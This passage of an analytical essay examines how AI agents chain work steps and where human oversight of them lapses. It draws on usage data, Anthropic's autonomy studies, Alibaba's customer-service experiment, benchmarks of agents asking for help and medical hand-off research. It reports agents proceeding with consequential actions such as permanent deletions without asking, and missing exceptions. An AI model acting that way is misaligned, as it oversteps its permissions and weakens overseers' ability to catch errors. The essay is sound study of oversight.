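An agent's mistakes can also lead it to make more mistakes later in the same run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. Its researchers read annotated failures on three tests and estimate that the agent kept repeating a mistake in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. These figures are rough because the researchers had to judge which failures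 counted, and whether a given step was correct is often a matter of opinion. Still, they suggest that an agent should start a new attempt without seeing the failed one, since seeing it may make the second attempt less likely to succeed than the first.

Some failed attempts also have effects that a retry can't undo. An agent can redraft a bad letter, but it can't unsend a claimant's medical details after sending them to the wrong hospital. In the claims example, the agent needs an average of 1.59 attempts per claim, or 59 failed attempts for every 100 claims. The formula counts 10 minutes of the adjuster's time for each failure but ignores any harm the agent did before she rejected the work. Its assumption that the agent can simply try again is reasonable for steps that only produce text, but poor for steps that send messages, move money or change records.

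### What the last output reveals

The remaining assumption is that the person can recognise every failure from the last output, in no more time than she would need to check the last step alone. Demirer and colleagues argue that even if each step in the chain added some checking time, chaining would still save time as long as the addition was shorter than the time needed to do that step separately. With retries, the limit can be much lower. The adjuster needs 8 minutes to record a claim by hand, but if she spent just over 2 extra minutes on the record every time she checked a file, chaining would save no time over recording the claim herself.

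Briefing also takes time, but the formula includes it only for the last step. A chain that starts right after a human decision, such as one from the payment to the letter, has to include the time it takes to pass that decision on.

If the adjuster does not go back to the record, she can catch only the mistakes that show in the file. She would probably notice a wrong name, because the documents would not match, but she might miss a wrong flood date, since the file could be complete and every document genuine. Reviewers also miss visible errors. If she overlooked one failed attempt in ten, 1.1% of the files she accepted would be faulty when she recorded the claims correctly herself, and 5.5% when the agent did both steps. In the long chains of identical steps, where only about 37% of attempts succeed, about one in seven of the results she accepted would be faulty. Better AI would not reduce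 that share if the firm kept lengthening its chains to match. In the formula, her oversights would even appear to save time. Her average time in the claims example would fall from 15.9 minutes to 15.0, because she would not ask for another attempt after accepting a bad file.

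## What usage data show about where agents work and who watches them

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the chain model on data covering 872 American occupations. The model predicts that the steps AI does in a workflow will be next to each other, that jobs whose AI-suitable steps are scattered will use less AI, and that AI will be more likely to do a step if it also does the steps beside it. The results broadly fit these predictions, though support for one of them is weak. The data contain almost nothing about whether anyone reviewed the work, so evidence on supervision has to come from other sources, mainly Anthropic's studies of its own customers.

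### Building the data

The steps come from O*NET, a US government database that lists about 18,000 tasks by occupation. In an earlier study by Eloundou and colleagues, human raters judged which of these tasks a language model could do in half the time without loss of quality. Demirer and colleagues identified the steps AI actually does from a dataset in which Anthropic had matched millions of Claude conversations to O*NET tasks. They then asked GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, to put each occupation's steps in the most reasonable order.

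Demirer and colleagues counted 2,347 steps, about 13% of the total, as done by AI. Another 1,017 appeared in the conversations, but Anthropic had withheld or could not classify the details, so the researchers treated them as manual. This choice probably makes real clusters of AI steps harder to find.

The order of the steps is the least certain part. Demirer and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten differently worded prompts, and the orders had an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.6. This means that two orders put a given pair of steps in the same sequence about 80% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The main results were similar with the other prompts. But language models can give consistent answers that are wrong about how people do a job, and the checks did not include watching anyone work.

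### Short chains

In these data, a chain is any unbroken run of AI steps, including a single step. The average chain has 1.45 steps, and the average occupation has 2.1 chains.

Some AI steps would be adjacent by chance. In a job with 20 steps, four of them done by AI, a random order produces runs of about 1.2 AI steps on average. To test whether chance could explain the chains in the real data, Demirer and colleagues shuffled the steps within each occupation 1,000 times. In another 1,000 placebo datasets, they assigned the AI labels at random across all occupations. Both methods produced shorter chains than in the real data. Shuffling within occupations is the better test, because AI use is concentrated in certain occupations and assigning the labels across all occupations removes that concentration.

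The real chains were short. If 1.45 is the average over all chains, at least 55% had a single step. The model assumes that a person checks only the last step of each chain, so even if everyone worked that way, only 0.45 of every 1.45 AI steps, or 31%, would be interior steps. Chains have probably become longer since then. Anthropic notes in its June 2026 Economic Index report that most Claude use a year earlier was conversation, while long agent sessions now make up a growing share.

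The steps of a chain in these data may also be unrelated. For example, one analyst might ask Claude to clean a dataset, and an analyst at a different firm might ask it to draft a report. Those steps form a chain of two if they are next to each other in the list for their occupation.

### Scattered steps

The model's fragmentation index requires the time and success rate of every step, which nobody has recorded. Demirer and colleagues use a simpler version. They treat each run of consecutive AI-suitable steps as one task, then divide the number of tasks that would remain by the original number of steps. If only recording and collecting suited AI at the claims desk, those two steps would merge, leaving four tasks from five steps and an index of 0.8. If only recording and calculating suited AI, nothing would merge because those steps are not adjacent, and the index would be 1.

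They then compared the index with the share of steps that AI does, holding constant the share of steps suited to AI. A negative coefficient on the index means that AI does a smaller share of the steps when they are more scattered.

| Which steps can form chains | No further controls | Within broad occupation groups | Within narrow occupation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict measure: those a language model speeds up by itself (14% of steps) | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
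| Broad measure: also those that need extra software (44% in total) | −0.23 | −0.21 | −0.14 |

All the coefficients on the broad measure are statistically significant, but none on the strict measure are. The broad coefficients are modest. Each additional pair of AI-suitable neighbours goes with 0.14 to 0.23 more steps done by AI, or about one more step for every four to seven pairs.

Demirer and colleagues reasonably attribute the weak results on the strict measure to the small number of steps that qualify. But the broad measure also has a problem, because the regression controls only for the share of steps that meet the strict definition. An occupation with many steps that need extra software will have more AI-suitable neighbours whatever the order of its steps, and it may also use more AI just because it has more of those steps. The broad coefficients could therefore partly reflect how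 many suitable steps an occupation has rather than how they are arranged. Controlling for the broad share as well would separate the two effects. Without that control, this test gives the model the least support of the three.

### The influence of neighbouring steps

The last test compares similar steps in different occupations. O*NET groups tasks into "detailed work activities", and Demirer and colleagues used 10,708 steps from 1,748 of these groups. The table shows how many percentage points more likely AI is to do a step if it also does a nearby one.

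| Nearby step done by AI | No further controls | Within broad occupation groups | Within narrow occupation groups | Within the same activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 12 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Just after | 12 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Two before | 7 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Two after | 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Controls reduce the original 12 points to 5, because some kinds of occupation and activity use more AI than others. Five points is still sizeable when AI does only about 13% of all steps. If most chains are one or two steps long, it also makes sense that only the nearest steps matter.

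When the steps are shuffled, a step with an AI neighbour is still more likely to be an AI step, because an occupation that uses a lot of AI has AI steps throughout, but near and distant neighbours matter equally. In the real order, the nearest neighbours matter more than in the shuffled data and distant ones tend to matter less, so a step's position makes a difference beyond the occupation's general level of AI use.

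### Why the tests do not establish a cause

The placebo tests make it unlikely that AI steps cluster by chance, but Demirer and colleagues do not claim that an AI step causes its neighbours to become AI steps. The steps may also cluster because similar steps end up next to each other. For example, GPT-5-mini might put two writing steps in a row, and both would suit AI. Shuffling separates such steps, so the real data would look more clustered than the shuffled data even if people decided about each step separately.

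Comparing steps within the same activity reduces this problem but does not remove it. Two workers might write similar reports, one after analysing data at her desk and the other after inspecting a building. The first already has Claude open, so she uses it for the analysis and the report, and she reads both results. The neighbour effect would appear even though neither worker skipped a check.

The labels also do not show whether the user checked the output. Anthropic classes a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, with little back-and-forth. The user may still read every word of the translation, which would make the step augmented in the chain model. Some steps labelled automated also come directly before a manual step, which the model rules out. Demirer and colleagues therefore combine the automated and augmented labels in their main tests.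 When they repeat the neighbour test for automated steps alone, the effects are smaller and often statistically insignificant.

There is fairly good evidence that AI steps cluster, but weaker evidence that they cluster because firms save on review. A stronger test would be to follow firms through an update that made the AI better at one step. If the chain model is right, some firms should then also give AI the step next to it and stop checking the work between the two steps.

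### How many actions involve a person

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy estimates that 73% of tool calls have a person in the loop, based on a random sample of 998,481 calls through the company's public API. Claude also rated the complexity of the goal behind each call. People had some visible involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

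Anthropic suggests that approving every action becomes impractical as the number of actions grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may submit a disproportionate share of complex tasks. The first explanation resembles the chain model, in which people check less often as the AI does more steps in a row. Anthropic could not measure users' experience on the interface, so it cannot tell how much each explanation contributes.

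Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that when Claude classified a call as having no human involvement, it was nearly always correct. Claude sometimes classified a call as having human involvement when it had none, because many records contain text from people who are not directing the agent, such as a user's message that the agent is moderating. The 73% figure is therefore an upper limit on the human involvement visible in the records.

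Most of the actions could do little damage. Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible, or about 8,000 calls in the sample. All these percentages are shares of actions rather than agents, so an agent that edits files 500 times for one task counts 500 times as much as an agent that sends one payment, and long programming tasks weigh heavily. Some of the riskiest calls seem to come from security tests, where nothing real was at stake.

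### Less oversight or a different kind

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

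Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since a person has to be watching the work to interrupt it for a good reason, and someone who approves each action has less need to interrupt.

The same figures are also consistent with less supervision. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and the data do not show whether they watched those turns. Many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other users stopped the agent because they had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they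 interrupt to provide context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

Experience may not be the cause of either trend. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions ran about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. They may also have attempted harder tasks, which need more correction. Some users probably moved from approving to watching, while others watched less. Anthropic could learn more by checking whether the people who interrupt most also approve everything automatically.

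Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. At least part of the decline in interventions may have been harmless, because a more reliable agent needs fewer corrections.

From October 2025 to January 2026, the agent's longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth, even when new AI models came out. In the chain model, a firm lengthens its chains suddenly when AI quality crosses a threshold. The smooth trend does not contradict this, because many users with different thresholds could produce it together, but growing trust would explain it just as well.

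By the middle of 2026, many Claude Code users let the agent run at least some commands without approval. In its article on auto mode, Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking, and that share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. In October, Anthropic announced that the automated check, already the default on several Claude Code plans, would become the default in most Claude apps too. A further fall in manual approvals would therefore be weak evidence of how much users trust their agents, because many users will never have chosen a setting.

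### When the agent asks for help

People also see an agent's work when it stops to ask a question. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic considers these stops an important kind of oversight.

The reasons for these stops suggest that the agent was mostly seeking input. In 35% of cases it offered a choice between approaches, in 21% it asked for diagnostic information or test results, and in 12% it lacked a password or other access. It asked for approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. A user who answers may notice a mistake, but only in the part of the work that the question shows her. An agent has a reason to ask when it cannot find a policy number, but usually not when it has misread a flood date. Anthropic cautions that Claude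 may ask unnecessary questions and may not stop at the right moments.

Answering agents also takes up people's time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's workforce, found that by August 2026 agents working interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for human input caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the workforce study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An overnight wait for an answer matters little if nobody needs the agent's work before morning.

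The amount of output is a more serious obstacle to supervision. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work visible and monitoring whole series of agent tasks. Adequate review would take less time than the estimate, because much of what an agent writes along the way doesn't need to be read. But the estimate shows why people with many agents may watch for signs of trouble and leave most of the output unread.

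### Delegation in chat and through the programming interface

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how completely users hand over their tasks. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) classed 77% of business use through the programming interface as automated, compared with about 50% of chat use. Anthropic reported that by November 2025, 45% of chat conversations were automated and 52% were augmented, meaning that the user worked on the task with Claude or learned from it. Use through the programming interface remained mostly automated.

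In chat, the share of conversations in which users simply gave Claude a task and took the result rose from 27% to 39% between January and August of that year, then fell back to 32%. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, encouraged people to work with Claude more closely.

The gap between chat and the interface comes partly from how the two products work. A person types each message in chat, while a firm's software sends the requests through the interface, often with nobody there to reply.

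In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic compares how much Claude decides by itself in different products, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scores 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work. About two thirds of the difference comes from users delegating more on the same kinds of task. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session has one human prompt. A gap of 0.26 points remains between sessions that use the same model, Sonnet, so better models in Claude Code don't explain the whole difference.

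The product's design therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, though people may also choose Claude Code because they want to hand over a whole blog post. Under either explanation, we still don't know how much they supervise. A user who goes through thirteen rounds of conversation must have read at least part of the drafts. After a single prompt, the user may publish the post unread or spend an hour rewriting it in another program.

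### Code changes at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

The 88% cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 73%, because a code change can take many tool calls. If an agent makes 50 calls to produce one change and an engineer corrects it once, the change counts as steered by a person, even if nobody looked at the other 49 calls. Steering also differs from review. An engineer could tell the agent what to build and never read the finished code, or could read and approve one of the 12% of changes that needed no steering.

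### Early adopters or lasting costs

Software engineering makes up almost half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study of autonomy, and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent. Agents may be concentrated in software only because programmers were the first to build and use them on a large scale. But bundling and setup costs would produce the same concentration. Code is text in standard formats, automatic tests can check much of it with little effort, and one connection to a firm's code can be reused for thousands of later tasks.

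If programmers are just early adopters, other fields should catch up as people learn to use agents. The Economic Index gives mixed evidence. Between August and November 2025, office and administrative work rose from 10% to 13% of API traffic, but computing and mathematical tasks also rose, from 44% to 46%. In chat, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell from 40% in March to 34% in November. These are shares of a fast-growing total, so office work could expand quickly without reducing coding's share.

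Anthropic's customers may also be unusual. Its study of autonomy cites Yang and colleagues' analysis of usage at Perplexity, an AI search company, where productivity and learning tasks dominated. The concentration in software may therefore partly reflect programmers' preference for Anthropic.

Programmers' own jobs offer better evidence against a pure early-adopter explanation. In its study of AI's effects on the labour market, Anthropic found that Claude covered 33% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while language models could in theory do 94%. These workers did not take up AI late, so a slow start cannot easily explain why so many of their tasks remain uncovered. But the 33% leaves out other companies' models, and the 94% may be too high. In an essay described by Fortune (2026), Anthropic economist Peter McCrory writes that no occupation in O*NET has all its tasks handled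 by Claude. He adds that complex work still depends on people to direct the systems and catch their errors.

Firms' own accounts fit the idea that job boundaries slow agents down. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations use agents for work with several stages, but only 16% use them for cross-team or end-to-end processes. The survey covered more than 500 technical leaders, according to Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025). The gap might close with time, since a firm would naturally try agents within one team first. But interviews at 58 client companies, described in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), suggest that time alone may not be enough, because the most valuable uses often required firms to reorganise roles and workplaces around AI. Both sources draw on people who already use AI or lead technical work, and Anthropic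 sells the agents in question.

Appel and colleagues found that the tasks firms ran most often through the interface tended to cost more to run than less common ones. Running costs evidently do not stop firms from automating valuable work. This fits the view that setup and review matter more, though the study measured neither.

Early adoption probably explains much of why half of agents' actions are in software. It explains less well why programmers delegate only part of their work, or why AI steps cluster even within narrow groups of occupations. To estimate how much bundling and setup costs contribute, researchers would have to measure both for each step of work and compare them with AI use.

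Even if other fields come to use agents as much as software engineering does, they may supervise them differently. Anthropic notes that people can test software and compare versions before releasing it, while checking work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it. An insurance adjuster cannot switch from approving an agent's actions to watching them as safely as an engineer can, because she has no equivalent of a software test for checking whether a coverage decision is right.

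### Review out of the provider's sight

Since a provider cannot see what customers do with an agent's output, the 73% may exaggerate or understate supervision. To see by how much, let d be the share of calls with no visible person whose output someone reviews later, before anything uses it. Let e be the share of the other calls whose output nobody reviews, either because Claude wrongly detected a person or because the person only answered a question. The unsupervised share of all calls is then

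0.27 × (1 − d) + 0.73 × e

| Assumption | Unsupervised calls |
|---|---|
| People later review 80% of the calls with no visible person, and all the others get a review (d = 0.8, e = 0) | 5% |
| People later review half of the first group and miss a tenth of the second (d = 0.5, e = 0.1) | 21% |
| Nobody reviews anything later, and a fifth of the second group gets no review (d = 0, e = 0.2) | 42% |

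The values of d and e are invented, but Anthropic's data don't rule out any of these rows. The 73% figure is compatible with almost every call being reviewed and with two in five going unreviewed. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range, because the missing information is in the customers' systems.

Individual firms can find out more. A software company can see whether an engineer approved an agent's code before it was added to the product. If the insurer's claims system records who opens each file, a manager can check whether the adjuster opened a claim after the agent's last change and before the letter went to the claimant. If she didn't, the step was unsupervised, but a record of her opening the claim doesn't prove that she reviewed the agent's work.

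## Whether hand-offs between people and agents leave steps unchecked

An adjuster who opens a claim can't catch a mistake that nothing in it would reveal. An *oversight gap* is a step whose errors no one is both assigned and able to catch before they do harm that the firm can't put right. An unsupervised step is not a gap if a later audit would catch its errors in time. A supervised step can be a gap if the supervisor can't recognize its errors, as when a trainee who has never seen a policy reads every letter before it goes out but can't tell that one promises too much.

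Gaps can open in four places:

| Place | What could go wrong at the claims desk |
|---|---|
| Instructions passed to the agent | The adjuster gives the agent the payment figure for the letter, but not her reason for leaving out the garage |
| Output passed back to a person | The agent finds two different repair dates, picks one and puts only that one in the file |
| Exceptions the agent should pass up | A claimant mentions that she had rented out the house, which may change the cover, and the agent carries on |
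| Interior steps | The agent misreads the flood date and goes on to request documents for the wrong day |

Interior steps touch no seam. The other gaps lie at a seam, or where the agent should have created one by asking.

### The argument that hand-offs leave gaps

Someone who fears that hand-offs to and from agents leave work unchecked can argue as follows:

1. People examine work mainly when it reaches them.
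2. Firms gain by having work reach people less often.
3. The person it reaches next lacks the context of the earlier steps.
4. No one has the job of checking those steps.

Errors in those steps therefore go uncaught more often than errors elsewhere.

People can sometimes check an agent's work before taking it over. At Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site in China, customer service workers could follow an AI agent's chats on a screen and take over at any time. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, counted 7,195 chats in which a worker took over. Workers stepped in unprompted in 19% of these chats, and after an alert from a monitoring algorithm in the other 81%. The count understates how much workers watched, because it leaves out chats where a worker watched and saw no reason to act.

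In the model of Demirer and colleagues, the gain from removing checks is the time saved by chaining steps. But a real insurer also loses money through errors, so it has a reason to keep some checks. It has more reason to check for overpayments, which it bears itself, than for wrongful refusals, which cost the claimant more than the insurer unless she complains.

Missing context also makes hand-offs costly in Gans's model. Unlike a colleague, an agent can pass on a complete log of what it did, but somebody has to read the log, and the agent's misunderstandings appear in it as facts. If the agent wrongly believes that the flood happened on 12 March, its summary will state that date as plainly as the claimant's name.

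Context is also preserved when the same person handles the steps before and after the agent's. The adjuster who left out the garage will notice if the agent's letter says it will be paid for. A clerk who reads the letter instead has no way of knowing that the adjuster left it out.

Even if an insurer makes the adjuster responsible for the whole claim, the adjuster may not have the task, or the time, to check a particular step. The adjuster may be to blame for a wrong flood date without ever having been told to compare the record with the claimant's form. Alibaba also assigned responsibility this way, with one named worker remaining responsible for completing each of the agent's chats.

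All four premises are plausible, but only the loss of context is a reason to worry about hand-offs themselves. If people examine work mainly when it reaches them, and firms profit from having it reach them less often, then the least examined work is the work that never passes between an agent and a person. That is a reason to worry about long chains of agent steps.

### The argument that hand-offs are where checks happen

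The opposite view is that hand-offs protect the work, because each return to a person is also a checkpoint. If three agent steps alternate with human ones and a person reads the final output, someone sees the result of all three. When the same three steps run in a row, a person directly sees only the last result. On this view, scattered work is slower but more closely watched, and the risk is in the steps inside a chain.

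Whether one more stop with a person leaves fewer uncaught errors depends on a simple comparison. It does if

e × (c₁ − c₀) > s

Here e is how often the agent gets the step wrong, c₁ is the chance that a person catches the error by checking right after the step, and c₀ is the chance that she would have caught it at the end. The variable s is how often the extra hand-offs introduce an error that nobody catches.

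Recording the claim is a case that supports the view that hand-offs help catch errors. Suppose the agent gets 5 records in 100 wrong, and the adjuster would catch 90% of these errors by comparing the record with the claimant's form, but only 30% by reviewing the finished file. Having her check each record before the agent continues would then prevent 3 uncaught errors per 100 claims. This extra hand-off is very unlikely to introduce as many new errors, because she only has to approve or correct the record.

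Another example supports the critics. Suppose the agent calculates payments and a clerk phones claimants when a repair bill is missing. A claimant tells the clerk that her brother mended the roof for free. He types "no bill available" into the form, and the agent pays the standard price of a roof. If the agent had emailed her instead, it would have had her own words. Suppose it would misread such replies in 1 claim in 100. Phoning can then prevent at most 1 error per 100 claims, so if the clerk's short notes mislead the agent in 2, emailing would lead to fewer errors.

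Progress in AI can make an extra stop either less or more valuable. As agents improve, e falls and the stop has fewer errors to catch, while errors from hurried notes stay as common as before. But firms also use better agents to build longer chains, and the reviewer at the final check is less likely to see errors from steps further back. That lowers c₀ and makes a stop in the middle more valuable.

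### Passing up exceptions

Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." In 2000, Garicano modeled how firms save experts' time this way. Workers try to solve the problems they meet and pass the rest to a more knowledgeable person, the solver. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents, which can take either role.

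In their version each worker takes on one problem and can solve a share z of all problems. Every request for help uses a fraction h of the solver's time, even if she doesn't know the answer. One solver can therefore support

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. Suppose an adjuster can answer 40 questions a day, so h is 1/40. If agents can settle 90% of claims alone, she can support 400 claims a day, and if they can settle 99%, she can support 4,000. She answers 40 questions either way, but sees one claim in ten in the first case and one in a hundred in the second.

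Who handles the exceptions depends on the AI's level of knowledge. If it is close to that of the firm's ordinary workers, the AI takes over routine work and people move towards handling exceptions. If it matches that of the experts, the least knowledgeable people still do the original work but bring their hard cases to the AI instead of a human expert.

The model was built to explain wages and the shape of firms, and it assumes that a worker who can't solve a problem always knows it and asks. An agent that misreads a flood date doesn't know that it has a problem. To see what difference this makes, let r be the share of its failures that the agent recognises. Only those lead to questions, so the number of claims per adjuster becomes 1/(h × r × (1 − z)). With agents that can settle 90% of claims:

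| Failures the agent recognises | Claims per adjuster per day | Questions she answers | Errors no one hears about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 40 | 0 |
| 60% | 667 | 40 | 27 |
| 35% | 1,143 | 40 | 74 |

An insurer that hires adjusters according to the length of their queue would hire fewer as its agents got worse at recognising their failures, because the agents would ask for help less often. The manager could not detect the problem from the number of questions alone, since an agent that fails at 10% of claims and recognises 35% of its failures asks as often as one that fails at 3.5% and recognises them all.

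### Agents that do not recognise an exception

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents notice missing information. They took 300 software and database tasks and removed or muddled several pieces of information in each. The agents could ask for what they needed through a tool that stood in for a well-informed colleague. The table gives the range across four leading models from early 2026, each with three attempts per task.

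| Tasks | Solved with all the information | Solved when the agent had to ask | Missing pieces it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 86–91% | 5–39% | 14–61% |
| Software | 67–85% | 1–9% | 24–36% |

The drop in solved tasks exaggerates the problem for ordinary work, because the researchers chose gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing, and missing a single gap usually meant failing the whole task. The last column is more useful, but even in the best result there, the model did not ask about roughly four gaps in ten. This weakness is probably not permanent. The tested models already have successors, and when Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, it improved on kinds of task it had not trained on.

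Better instructions at the start would solve only part of the problem. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing pieces when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Many gaps appear only during the work, so neither the person nor the agent can see them when the person briefs the agent and leaves.

An agent may also have all the facts but lack permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios, such as tidying a folder by permanently deleting a file. Each model judged a proposed action in some tests and did the task itself with simulated tools in others. Every model stopped to ask less often when it was acting, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the difference may be harmless, because the acting models did not see the proposed action and could choose a milder one that needed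 no permission. But an insurer that tests an agent by asking what it would do may overestimate how often it will stop to ask.

Three of the models also took tests in which a written policy settled each case, and they followed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. An agent is therefore much more likely to obey "ask before refusing any claim" than "ask if something seems unusual". But a written rule covers only exceptions that somebody foresaw. In the scenarios without a written rule, even Pochampally's three human judges often disagreed about whether the agent should go ahead.

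In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent estimates its chance of success as it works and passes the task to a stronger model once that seems worthwhile. The mathematical guarantee on its performance depends on how accurate those estimates are, and in simulations the method fails when they are poor. The method can reduce unrecognised exceptions only if the agent can already tell fairly well when it is wrong.

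Exceptions that an agent does recognise may still have to wait for a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only occasionally and answers at most one question at a time. An agent that searches a little longer for an answer may not need to interrupt her, which leaves her free for the others. For a single agent with nothing else to do, the best strategy depends on how many of its searches have already failed. At the claims desk, an agent could reasonably look for a missing policy number twice before asking, but searching won't help if the agent hasn't noticed that anything is missing.

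### A field experiment with customer service chats

Alibaba used a separate algorithm, rather than the agent itself, to monitor chats and alert a worker when the agent could not handle a request or the customer was getting annoyed. For 17 days in August 2024, Alibaba gave the agent to 302 randomly chosen workers, while 345 others continued to handle every chat themselves. The agent took only standard requests, and the workers supervising it also handled harder chats themselves.

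For the standard requests, the agent shortened chats but lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. It had no clear effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within a week. Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by how a person became involved, and compared each with a similar chat that a worker in the other group handled from start to finish.

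| How a person took over | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert: problem beyond the agent | 44% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Alert: customer frustrated | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No one took over | 35% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

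(The changes in length are exact conversions of the study's logarithmic estimates, which its text reads directly as percentages.)

In the largest group, an alert passed on a problem that was too hard for the agent, and the customer got as good a result as from a person alone, though it took longer. This suggests that hand-offs from agents to people are not bad in themselves. They went badly when the customer was already frustrated. Alerts about frustrated customers tended to come late in the chat, and workers then wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than after other takeovers. Wang and colleagues conclude that timing matters most, because workers make less effort once a chat seems beyond saving.

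That is plausible, but the experiment did not randomise when workers took over. One group was selected for frustration, while the matched chats include contented customers too, so some of the difference would appear even if every takeover had been perfect. Chats where workers stepped in early may also have been easier to rescue. A firm could settle the question by randomly varying how much frustration triggers an alert.

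The chats that no person took over are the closest the study comes to unsupervised work. Customers liked these chats much less but did not come back more often, so the agent seems to have solved their problems about as well as a person would have, as far as customers could tell. Repeat contacts can reveal a parcel that never arrived, but not a refund that was too small if the customer accepted it.

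Ratings rose by 0.09 points for chats that the supervising workers still handled alone. Wang and colleagues found that these workers switched away from such chats less often, which suggests that the agent had freed some of their attention. A quality bonus may also have contributed, since it applied to these chats but not to the standard ones.

The experiment applies to the claims desk better than most evidence, because it involved real workers, real customers and hand-offs in the middle of a task. Its agent used a language model from 2024, so its failure rates are out of date. A more lasting difference is that customers in a chat notice many errors immediately and complain, which sets off an alert, but nobody complains while an agent is assembling an insurance file.

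### Structured hand-offs between doctors

Hospitals have studied hand-offs for much longer. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a hand-off as a transfer of information and accountability between two professionals. Amy Starmer and her team developed I-PASS, a fixed order for the conversation that starts with how ill the patient is.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) compared errors before and after junior doctors at nine hospitals learned a handoff method. The study covered 10,740 patient admissions.

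| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Unavoidable harm, which better hand-offs should not affect, hardly changed (last row), so it is less likely that the later patients were simply healthier. But there was no comparison group of hospitals without the programme, so other safety measures introduced at the same time could explain part of the improvement. The fall in errors was statistically significant at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign, and the figures cannot separate their effects from that of the fixed order.

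The better hand-offs took about as long as the old ones, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4. If a firm can lower s, the errors caused by passing work on, without slowing anyone down, more of its hand-offs will catch more errors than they cause.

The evidence is weaker for a version used in orthopaedic surgery. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* reports that 70% of the staff who answered a survey thought communication and safety had improved, but staff opinion alone is weak evidence that they had. Readmissions, infections and other complications did not differ significantly between 1,012 patients before the change and 972 after it. Those outcomes have many causes besides hand-offs, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

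Neither study gives the number of errors per hand-off, since a patient may be handed off many times during one stay. In anaesthesia, where colleagues relieve each other during long operations, AHRQ PSNet's *Tacit Handover Overt Mishap* lists wrong drugs and wrong doses among the results of poor hand-offs, but notes a lack of good data on how often they happen. Hand-offs between doctors can also protect patients, because a relieving anaesthetist may notice a mistake that the first one has stopped seeing.

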